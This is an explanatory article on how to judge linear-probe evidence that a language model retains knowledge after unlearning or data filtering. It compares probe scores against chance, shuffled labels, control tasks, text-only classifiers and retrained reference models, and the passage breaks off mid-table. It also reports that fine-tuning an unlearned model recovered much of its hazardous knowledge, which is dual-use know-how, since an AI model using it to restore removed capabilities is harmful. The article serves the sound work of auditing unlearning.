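# Interpreting linear probe results against reference baselines for retained knowledge in language models

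## What a linear probe measures, and what it means for a model to retain knowledge

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations without changing the model. If the classifier learns to predict some property from those activations, the activations carry information about that property. Researchers first used probes to study how neural networks represent images and grammar. They now also use them to check whether a language model holds knowledge that its developer tried to remove or to keep out of its training.

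Suppose a developer changes a language model so that it no longer answers questions about a certain family of toxic chemicals. On four-option questions about them, the model now picks the right option about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. A researcher then trains a linear probe on the model's activations, and the probe picks the right option for 41% of the questions in a fresh test set. This score alone doesn't show whether the model still knows some or all of the chemistry, because a probe might also score 41% on a model that had never read about these chemicals.

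### Hidden states, layers and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation at that layer. Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state also depends on the tokens before it, so the state at the end of a question can carry information about the whole question. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

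A linear probe repeats that last step with a different set of labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it this form for image classifiers:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row per label, b is a list with one number per label, and p holds the probabilities that the probe assigns to the labels. Wh + b gives each label a score. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the labels are the options A to D and their scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the powers are about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, so the probe's answer is A. With two labels, one row of weights is enough, and the probe computes w·h + b and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*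 (2026) uses this version.

To train a probe, a researcher collects labeled items, runs each one through the model, and saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. An optimizer then adjusts W and b to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The model's own weights stay fixed, which Alain and Bengio ensure by blocking the training signal from flowing back into the network. The optimization problem is convex, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

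A probe is judged by its score on items left out of its training set, because a probe with 4,096 weights per label and a few hundred training items can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that its readings would then be meaningless. How different the test items must be from the training items depends on the question. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a strict test in which rules generate the training sequences and fine-tuning (a further round of training) deletes some of those rules. The probe is trained only on sequences built from the remaining rules and tested on the deleted ones, so it cannot learn a deleted rule from its own training data.

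Researchers usually train one probe per layer and then choose among them. *LUMOS* (2026) selects a layer using a separate development set, then evaluates that layer's probe on the test set. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* instead reports the highest test accuracy of any layer. This biases the result slightly upward, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

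*More Room for Language* (2024) gives the usual reason for keeping the classifier linear even though a bigger one would score higher. The aim is to measure what the language model already stores, and a more flexible classifier could learn the task by itself. Alain and Bengio found that probes on deeper layers of image models did better, although no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it. To explain this, they compare a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code with the same photograph shown as a picture. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. A probe score therefore measures how easily a property can be extracted from a hidden state with a linear rule, and a hidden state can contain a property in a form that no linear rule can extract.

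### Three common set-ups

In the simplest design, the model reads a statement, or a question followed by a candidate answer, and the probe predicts from the hidden state at the last token whether the statement or answer is correct. For each question, *LUMOS* gives the probe one correct and one incorrect answer, with the incorrect one taken from the model's own mistakes where there are any. The paper reports the average probability that the probe gives to the correct answers in the test set, and treats it as a measure of knowledge retention. Because this average leaves out the incorrect answers, a probe that called every answer 90% likely to be correct would score 0.9. A safer summary is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly drawn correct answer above a randomly drawn incorrect one. It is 0.5 for a probe with no information and 1 for a perfect one.

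The invented case uses a different design, in which the probe picks the correct answer from four options. The model reads the question with its options, and the probe predicts the letter of the correct one. Alternatively, a true-or-false probe scores each option in turn, and the highest-scoring option becomes the answer. Tests of hazardous knowledge often use this design. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of RMU, an unlearning method, attached linear probes to intermediate layers and measured leakage by multiple-choice accuracy. Random guessing among four options gives an accuracy of about 25%.

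Other researchers focus on texts rather than facts, and train probes to separate memorized text from unmemorized text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) uses texts such as the opening of the MIT software license, which Pythia-70M, a very small language model, can recite almost word for word. It pairs each memorized text with a control of similar length, style and vocabulary that the model has not memorized. The license begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". With a single pair, any probe can succeed by using differences in the tokens, so the paper trains probes on several pairs and tests them on a pair left out of training. A probe can classify that pair only if memorized texts have something in common in the hidden states. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel,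 Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether a probe can tell that a text belonged to the data that the model should have forgotten.

These designs measure different things. A model's activations may indicate that a passage is familiar even when nobody can decode any of the passage's facts from them. A model may also retain a fact long after losing the sentence it learned the fact from.

### Unlearning and filtering

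The question of retention arises in two settings. The first is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on the target material, the texts or facts whose retention is at issue. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give a strict definition in *Position*. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning is exact if the changed model comes from the same distribution of models that training from scratch on D without F would produce. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured on either weights or behaviour, stays below a chosen tolerance.

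Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive for most purposes, so developers use other methods. Some lower the probability of particular outputs, while others train the model to refuse or overwrite one fact with another. RMU changes the hidden states at chosen layers, which matters here because a probe takes hidden states as its input. Yoon and colleagues would not call any of these methods "unlearning" unless a comparison with a retrained model supports the claim. They also point out that WMDP, a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, identifies no subset of training data to delete. Developers who use it try to lower a score, and "as if it had not been trained on the target material" has no exact meaning until someone specifies which texts count as that material.

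The second setting is data filtering. Before training begins, the developer removes the target material from the pretraining data, the huge body of text on which a model first trains. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on models whose developers filtered out text related to dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Strictly speaking, such a model has nothing to retain unless the filter let something through. An above-chance probe score on it points either to a leaky filter or to some way of reaching the answers without the filtered texts. An above-chance score on an unlearned model has the same two possible explanations, with incomplete removal in place of the leaky filter.

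### What counts as retained

Retained knowledge is information that a model holds in its weights because it was trained on the target material. That definition has two parts, a place and a cause, and most definitions of knowledge in language models cover only the first. The most careful of them comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. For one question they take every pair made of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, score all the answers by some method, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

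K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When answers were scored by the model's probability of generating them, three pairs were ranked correctly, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly. Ranking is a better test than classifying single statements as true or false, because a probe can learn to flag answers the model is unsure about, and a model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

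However, K does not distinguish facts the model learned from the target material from facts it learned elsewhere. To find out where the knowledge came from, a researcher has to compare the model with one that was never trained on the material, which is the comparison that the strict definition of unlearning relies on. Retained knowledge is therefore easy to confuse with several related concepts.

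A model that refuses a question or answers it wrongly may still hold the right answer, and Reisizadeh and colleagues show algebraically how this can happen. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix. Suppose that moving the hidden state in a certain direction adds the same amount to every score. The softmax cancels this addition, so the next-token probabilities don't change. Information written along that direction therefore has no effect on the next token, but a probe can read it because the probe has its own matrix. Their theorem also covers additions that are only approximately equal. If they differ from a common value by at most ε, the information that reaches the output is at most ε² times the variance of the signal, while the lower bound on the information in the hidden state does not depend on ε. The algebra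 shows only that a model can store information with little or no effect on its output, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given unlearning method leaves a model in that condition.

The information a probe can decode from activations is closer to retained knowledge, but still differs from it. A hidden state depends on both the weights and the input text, so the probe may be decoding information that came from the input. The same caution applies to what Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge. They compare the hidden states of the original and unlearned models, and split the information about one label (whether a text belonged to the data to forget) into parts unique to each model and a part that both share. The shared part is the residual knowledge. But if the forgotten texts differed from the others in topic or style, both models' hidden states would reflect that difference,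 and the shared part would be large even if neither model remembered any of the texts. Belinkov (2021) also points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe finds a correlation between activations and a property but does not show that the model uses that property to produce its output.

A model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from others that remain. If a developer deletes the fact that Carl is Anna's grandfather but leaves the facts that Carl is Beth's father and Beth is Anna's mother, the deleted fact follows from the other two. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets the harder goal of removing a fact along with enough others that it can't be deduced, and in its data on family relations a single fact can require more than ten deletions. By the definition above, an answer that the model deduces from material that did not have to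 be removed is not retained knowledge. Yoon and colleagues similarly hold that if a permitted document also contains the fact, a retrained model would learn it, and a correctly unlearned model should still have it.

General competence, meaning the reasoning and background knowledge that let a model reach an answer it was never taught, is harder to distinguish from retained knowledge when the target material taught a skill. One example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the model kept the general ability it gained from those solutions, its failure to reproduce them would be little evidence that it had forgotten them. If a model retrained without the solutions lacks that ability, then the ability is itself a trace of them. General competence is therefore separate from retained knowledge only when it came from other sources.

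Finally, further training can bring lost answers back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Facts that return in this way were very probably in the weights all along, and this kind of test can expose knowledge that a linear probe misses. Quick recovery of the facts in the fine-tuning data is much weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because a capable model also learns new facts from fine-tuning.

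### From a score to a claim

Researchers commonly reason from a high probe score to the claim that the model still knows the material. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, trained probes on a model that other researchers had tried to make forget the Harry Potter books. On easy questions the probes did as well as on the original model, and they took this as a sign of latent knowledge. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) a probe that still works after a forgetting procedure leads to the verdict that the forgetting was "shallow". The reasoning needs three premises:

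1. The score exceeds what an uninformed probe would get.
2. The label comes from the model's activations, and not from the wording of the items or from what the probe learned by itself.
3. The information is there because of exposure to the target material, and not because the answer is plausible (likely to sound right, whether or not it is true) or because the model can work it out.

Each can fail while the others hold. Belinkov illustrates the problem with the first by imagining a probe that scores 87.8 and asking whether that is high or low, which can't be answered without something to compare it with. The 41% in the invented case is above the 25% expected from blind guessing, but if the longest option were correct in 41% of the questions, a probe could get that score by measuring length. Even if neither chance nor wording explains the score, general knowledge might, since a student who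 had taken only a general chemistry course might also get 41% on questions about chemicals the course never mentioned.

Comparing an unlearned model with the original does not test the exposure premise. Both models in the Harry Potter experiment had been trained on text about Harry Potter. Equal scores on easy questions could mean that the unlearned model kept its knowledge, or that a model with no exposure to the books could answer them too. The following sections examine the three premises in turn.

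A probe that scores at chance does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone. Belinkov quotes researchers who made this inference with a qualification, writing that a property a classifier cannot predict is absent from the representation, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models that had seen each fact in only one wording memorized their training data, but a linear probe could not read the facts from the hidden states of the names they concerned. The strict test on deleted rules is similarly ambiguous. Its probe succeeds only if the model represents a deleted rule in the same way as the rules it kept, so a low score could mean that the rule is gone or that its representation has changed.

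A score below chance is the most misleading kind of failure. Rupa and Andy found that one way of altering a model can reverse a probe's predictions without removing the information the probe uses. A two-label probe that gets every test item wrong has still separated the classes perfectly, but with the labels swapped, so an auditor who took its 0% accuracy as evidence of successful deletion would be wrong. Rupa and Andy therefore use the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and compare it with the same statistic computed on shuffled labels.

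## What a probe can score without any stored knowledge: chance, arbitrary labels and wording

Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, but a probe can score higher without learning anything from the hidden states. Suppose the correct answer is C in 310 of 1,000 test questions, and about as often in the training questions. In softmax(Wh + b), the term b does not depend on the hidden state h, so training can leave W near zero and raise the entry of b for C. The probe then answers C every time and scores 31%. The chance level, which is the expected score of a probe whose inputs carry no information about the label, can therefore be as high as the share of the most common label, known as the majority-class baseline. Shuffling each question's options before the model reads them brings this baseline back to about 25%.

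Tests with two labels can be far more lopsided. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on as few as one spam email alongside 1,750 legitimate ones. On a test set with 10 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones, a probe that called every email legitimate would be right 99.4% of the time. The same probe would score 50% on the test sets they use, which are half spam.

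### Luck and the choice of layer

An uninformed probe's score also varies from one test set to the next. If it answers n independent questions with probability p of being right on each, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 four-option questions, the standard error of chance accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of uninformed probes would score between 22.3% and 27.7%, so the hypothetical score of 41% would be almost 12 standard errors above chance. For 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points, and 41% is less than 4 standard errors above chance.

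Those figures apply to one probe, and the expected score is higher when a researcher trains a probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and reports only the best. If the 32 scores were independent, the highest would be about 27.8% on 1,000 questions, which is 2.07 standard errors above the average.

| Test questions | Standard error | Expected best of 32 uninformed layers | Level that the best of 32 exceeds 5% of the time |
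|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 34.0% | 37.8% |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27.8% | 29.0% |

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds an update to the hidden state it receives. Probes on neighboring layers therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and the true expected maximum lies between 25% and the figure in the table. The exact value is hard to calculate with a formula, which is one reason to estimate chance by experiment.

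Test questions may not be independent. If a researcher builds 1,000 questions by wording each of 100 facts in ten ways, a probe that gets one wording right will often get the other nine right too. The standard error is then closer to the 4.3 points expected from 100 independent questions than to the 1.4 points expected from 1,000.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates what the whole procedure would score if the hidden states had nothing to do with the labels. It works as follows:

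1. Train the probe on the real labels and record its test score.
2. Reassign the training labels at random among the training items. Each label keeps its frequency but loses its connection to the hidden states.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels and score it on the test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. The resulting scores form the shuffled-label null, a picture of what the procedure produces when there is nothing to find.
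5. Count the shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If four of the 200 shuffled probes matched the real score, the p-value would be 5/201, or about 2.5%. Shuffling preserves the label frequencies, so a probe that gains accuracy by always answering C also gains it on the shuffled labels, and the test needs no separate correction for the majority class.

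Any choice the researcher makes after seeing scores must be repeated in each shuffle. For one measurement on Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy replaced every accuracy below 50% with its complement, then took the highest accuracy over five depths. When they repeated both steps in each of 200 shuffles, the 95th percentile of the null distribution was 0.929, so an uninformed analysis would reach about 93% accuracy or higher one time in twenty.

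That experiment has only seven memorized texts, which explains much of this. Each text is presented after 24 different neutral openings, but the 24 versions are not 24 separate tests. In a simulation of uninformed probes, Rupa and Andy found that the replacement step alone raises the average accuracy from 0.500 to 0.656 with seven texts and to 0.572 with thirty. In seven coin tosses, the share of whichever side comes up more often also averages 0.656.

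A low p-value from a label-shuffling test shows little more than that the probe's score is unlikely to be due to chance. Shuffling breaks every connection between the labels and the hidden states, including those that run through the wording of the items, so a probe that only detects telltale words will easily pass the test.

### What the probe learns by itself

Shuffled labels also don't measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Each item's label is random, so even a probe flexible enough to fit the training items perfectly scores at chance on the test items. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a different kind of arbitrary label, which a probe can learn and apply to new sentences.

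Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe must label each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it fixed. If "walk" is assigned the adjective tag, it is labeled an adjective in every training and test sentence, whatever its role. The language model cannot have learned these assignments, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe can get them right only by recognizing the word in the hidden state and remembering which tag goes with it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same procedure for a tagging dataset in African languages.

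Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on arbitrary ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored about the same on real tags (97.3%) but much higher on arbitrary ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

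The linear probe's 71.2% matters for retention tests because it means that even a linear probe can memorize. Suppose a true-or-false probe trains on statements about a set of chemicals, and the test statements concern the same chemicals. If most training statements about one chemical happen to be false, the probe can learn to call everything that mentions it false. A control task would give each chemical a random label and apply it to every statement about that chemical. A high control score would show that the probe can recognize the names and attach labels to them. Testing on chemicals that were kept out of the training set prevents the probe from using these memorized labels.

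Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy. But the control score also depends on the representations being probed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on arbitrary tags dropped substantially when the probes moved from a trained model to a randomly initialized one. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate on real tags than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

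Comparing an original and an unlearned model with the same probe and questions does not guarantee that the probe's own learning cancels out, because unlearning may have changed how easily the probe can recognize words. A careful researcher would run the control task on each model.

### The dispute over simple probes

Selectivity favors simple probes, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is a mistake. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

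I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Over enough data, a probe's average loss in bits cannot fall below H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound. For English part-of-speech tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a probe on BERT, another language model from 2018, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's hidden states carried at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. On this view, a researcher should always use the best-scoring probe, however complex.

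They also object to control tasks directly. A word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. They argue that maximizing selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, and they see no reason to penalize memorization when learning a language involves so much of it.

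If every sentence produces distinct hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that their argument implies that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the model. This matters for retention tests because the text of a chemistry question determines its correct answer. By this measure, the hidden states of a model that has never read any chemistry contain the full answer. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the chemistry itself from enough labeled questions. A model that knows the chemistry differs in that a simple probe can find the answer after seeing few examples. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should concentrate on ease of extraction, but they don't offer a way to measure it.

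Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's original question. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best predictions anyone could make from the hidden state. A low loss can come from a large I(T; R), meaning a rich representation, or from a small KL, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. So it makes sense to ask which one explains a good score. They also show algebraically that selectivity, when computed from losses, has almost the same error as the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues propose, which replaces the hidden state with a stripped-down version and keeps the real labels. Their experiments are less convincing. Over more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was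 only 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate just as weakly.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) directly measures how easily a probe learns to predict labels from hidden states. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the online code, she sends the first small block without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so confident mistakes use many more bits than confident correct predictions. They retrain on everything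 sent so far before each new block, and the total number of bits is the description length. If a probe needs few examples to find the pattern, most blocks take few bits.

On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on arbitrary ones. The difference was much larger in the online code, which needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the arbitrary ones. Voita and Titov also found that description length stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not. Description length could also be calculated for the invented chemistry test. Sending 1,000 four-option answers without a probe takes 2,000 bits, so a total well below that would mean that the probe found a usable pattern from relatively few examples.

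### Wording baselines

The most direct way to check whether the words of an item give away its label is to train a classifier on the text alone, without a language model, and compare its score with the probe's. Permutation tests and control tasks do not detect this. Clues in the answer options need separate treatment, because an option can sound right without containing any word that gives it away.

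Tsatsos, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran this check in October 2026 on probes for harmful requests, using four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training set was XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Each test held out a whole type of prompt together with its counterpart. The text-only classifiers used counts of single words, word pairs or short character sequences, or just the prompt's length.

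The best text classifier, which used character sequences, reached an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using length reached 0.508, which is practically chance. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, beating the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. Tsatsos then tested the same classifiers on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors that contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840, so the margin was only 0.03 to 0.20. For Llama 3.1 8B, where the margin was smallest, the uncertainty ranges of the probe and the text classifier overlapped. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

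A probe's margin over a classifier that uses only the words therefore depends on the test set as much as on the probe. Tsatsos also cites an earlier 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, in which word-count classifiers matched probes at detecting malicious inputs. Even a large margin doesn't show that the model has stored knowledge of the target material. A word-based classifier trained on 450 prompts has no information about which words mean the same thing, whereas a language model's hidden states place related words close together. A probe can use this even if the model has read nothing specifically about the topic.

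A stronger baseline uses the embedding layer, which holds each token's vector before the model has combined it with its neighbors. A probe at this layer can use what the model learned about individual words, but not the context. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT's hidden states beat these vectors on part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages. On a harder task, labeling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty. If the probe uses only the last token, that token's embedding may represent only a period, so averaging the embeddings of all the tokens makes a fairer baseline.

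A randomly initialized model has the same architecture as the tested model but random weights, so its layers mix the tokens of a text without having learned how. Hewitt and Liang tried an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, and a linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for the second layer of the fully trained ELMo. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, since probes on the untrained network relied much more on recognizing individual words. Looking only at accuracy could therefore hide what training taught the second layer about parts of speech.

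### Memorized texts and their paraphrases

Rupa and Andy combine several of these baselines in one study, which shows how much each one removes from the probe's score. Their eight texts for Pythia-70M are four software licenses, a Creative Commons notice, two standard fragments of Python code and the "lorem ipsum" filler. They use seven texts for GPT-2 Medium and five for Mistral-7B. They count a text as memorized if the model's average log-probability per token is above −2.0, a typical probability of about 14% per token. The MIT license is well above this at −0.624, or 54%.

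Each memorized text has a paraphrase as its matched control, and both appear after each of the 24 neutral openings. At each depth of the network, Rupa and Andy train a linear probe to separate memorized texts from controls, using the last-token hidden states from all but one pair. They test the probe on the 48 versions of the remaining pair, repeat this for every pair and average the accuracies, a procedure called leave-one-sequence-out testing.

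They compare the result with two nulls. For the shuffled-label null, they permute the training labels each time they hold out a text. Its accuracy is near 50% on average, but with so few texts it varies by depth, from 37.5% to 54.9% on Pythia-70M. For the matched-paraphrase null, which they call pure distinguishability, they add a second paraphrase of each text and repeat the whole procedure with first paraphrases as one class and second paraphrases as the other. For the MIT license, the first paraphrase denies permission and the second begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". The model has memorized neither set of paraphrases, so any accuracy above chance must come from differences in wording or style that recur across texts.

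On Pythia-70M this null stays close to 50%. In the middle of the network it reaches roughly 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. Without it, a researcher would have taken accuracies of that size as evidence of memorization. Rupa and Andy therefore subtract it at each depth:

gap = accuracy on memorized texts against paraphrases − accuracy on first against second paraphrases

| Model | Texts | Average gap over layers | Largest gap (depth) |
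|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 (21) |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 (11) |

The largest gap between the probe and the null on Pythia-70M is 0.537 (0.992 minus 0.455). About 0.045 of that gap exists only because the null happened to fall below 0.5 at that depth.

The uncertainty in these gaps depends on what the researcher resamples. Rerunning the Pythia-70M probes with five random seeds left the gap unchanged to four decimal places, because the fitting procedure gives the same solution each time. On GPT-2 Medium, resampling the neutral openings gave a 95% interval from 0.184 to 0.203, and holding out each memorized text in turn gave gaps from 0.095 to 0.250. The last range is the most relevant because the claim is about memorized texts in general and the study has only a handful of them.

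Rupa and Andy also built a larger set for Pythia-70M from the Pile, the public collection of documents it trained on, so the model had seen these texts during training. From 4,000 documents they took the 30 that the model reproduced best, with 98% of the tokens correct, and drew controls from those it reproduced worst. The gap peaked at +0.413, and at that depth the probe's accuracy was 10.5 standard deviations above a null from 200 shuffles. But 28 of the 30 best-reproduced documents came from GitHub, and some code is easy to continue whether or not a model has memorized it, so the probe may partly be detecting how predictable a text is.

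Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary more tightly by using memorized and control continuations that shared an opening and a similar mix of tokens. Accuracy on unseen items then ranged from 0.590 to 0.727 across the layers. This is above 0.5 but much lower than the 0.992 in the main experiment, which suggests that wording contributed a good deal to that result. However, the deep probe was evidently not just detecting legal language. When they gave the GPT-2 Medium probe 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized, it classified 14.9% of them as memorized at depth 21, compared with 93.9% at the embedding layer.

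The design can also miss memorization. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on one new string until the model assigned each token a probability of about 99%. Their probe, trained on the naturally memorized texts, scored 0.500 on this string at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. The string, learned quickly through fine-tuning, did not share whatever the licenses have in common in the hidden states.

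The most troubling result is that a randomly initialized Pythia-70M, which has memorized nothing, had an average gap of +0.188 on the seven-text set that Rupa and Andy use for this comparison, against +0.323 for the trained model. The untrained model therefore shows almost three fifths of the "memorization-specific" gap. The matched-paraphrase null probably misses something because it compares two edited texts, while the main test compares an original with an edited one. If editing leaves a recognizable trace, such as an unusual choice of words, that trace can increase the gap only in the main test.

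The two models differ more clearly by depth. The random model's gap was largest in the first layer, at +0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. The trained model's gap peaked at +0.643 in the fourth layer and was still +0.241 in the last. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deeper layers, which is reasonable, but it makes the average gap a poor choice of main result. Subtracting the random model's average gap from the trained model's leaves 0.135. Some of that remainder may reflect general knowledge of English, Python and the usual phrasing of software licenses, which the random model lacks but a model trained on everything except the eight texts would also have learned.

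## Reference models that never saw the material

A never-exposed reference is a model comparable to the tested one but trained without the target material. If the two models differ only in exposure to that material, the difference between their probe scores is the effect of exposure.

Chance can't serve as the baseline for retained knowledge, because the hidden states of any trained language model carry a lot of information, whether or not the model saw the target material. In the invented chemistry case, the probe scores 41%, 16 points above chance. If the same probe scores 26% on a model that never read about these chemicals, exposure accounts for 15 of those 16 points. If it scores 39% on that model, the tested model is only 2 points ahead. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two independent scores of this size has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 2-point lead is no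 real evidence of retained chemistry.

Chance accuracy is a good baseline only for arbitrary facts, such as a randomly drawn phone number listed among other random numbers, because nobody who hadn't seen the number could do better than guess.

### Retraining from scratch

Exact unlearning is defined by comparison with a reference, a model retrained without the material to forget. The definition refers to a distribution of such models because retraining with different random seeds produces different models. A researcher therefore needs several retrained models to know how much their probe scores vary.

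Retraining takes more and more compute when deletion requests arrive one after another, a case that Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) study in *FIT to Forget*. After the tenth request, the ideal reference is a model trained on everything except the material in the first ten. *FIT to Forget* tests up to 300 requests in a row, so a full comparison would take 300 retrained models even with one seed each. SISA reduces the compute by splitting the training data into shards and retraining only on the shard that a request affects, but Xu, Du and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for large language models.

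A retrained reference is valid only if everything except the target material stays the same. The architecture and optimizer settings are easy to copy, but the amount of training is easier to get wrong. Deleting data leaves fewer tokens to train on, and a model with less training may score lower regardless of which data was deleted. The probes must also use the same questions, split into training and test items, token position and rule for choosing a layer. Researchers should apply that rule to each model separately, because the layer from which an answer is easiest to decode can change between training runs.

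If a developer deletes a chemistry handbook from the training data and retrains, the reference model may still learn the same facts from a review article that paraphrases the handbook or a forum post that quotes it. This raises the reference's score, so the tested model appears to have retained less than it did. The higher score is an error only if the target is the chemistry itself, in which case the developer should have deleted the review article too. If the target is just the handbook, the article is permitted and the higher score is correct.

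### Image classifiers retrained without one class

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain many times, so researchers can run the whole comparison on them. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) work mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They train one network on all ten classes and others without the 5,000 airplane images, and apply seven published unlearning methods to the original network. For the probe test, they freeze each network, train only a new linear layer on images of all ten classes with their original labels, and measure how many of the airplanes it recognizes.

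| Network | Airplanes recognized by the network itself | Airplanes recognized by the probe | Other classes recognized by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
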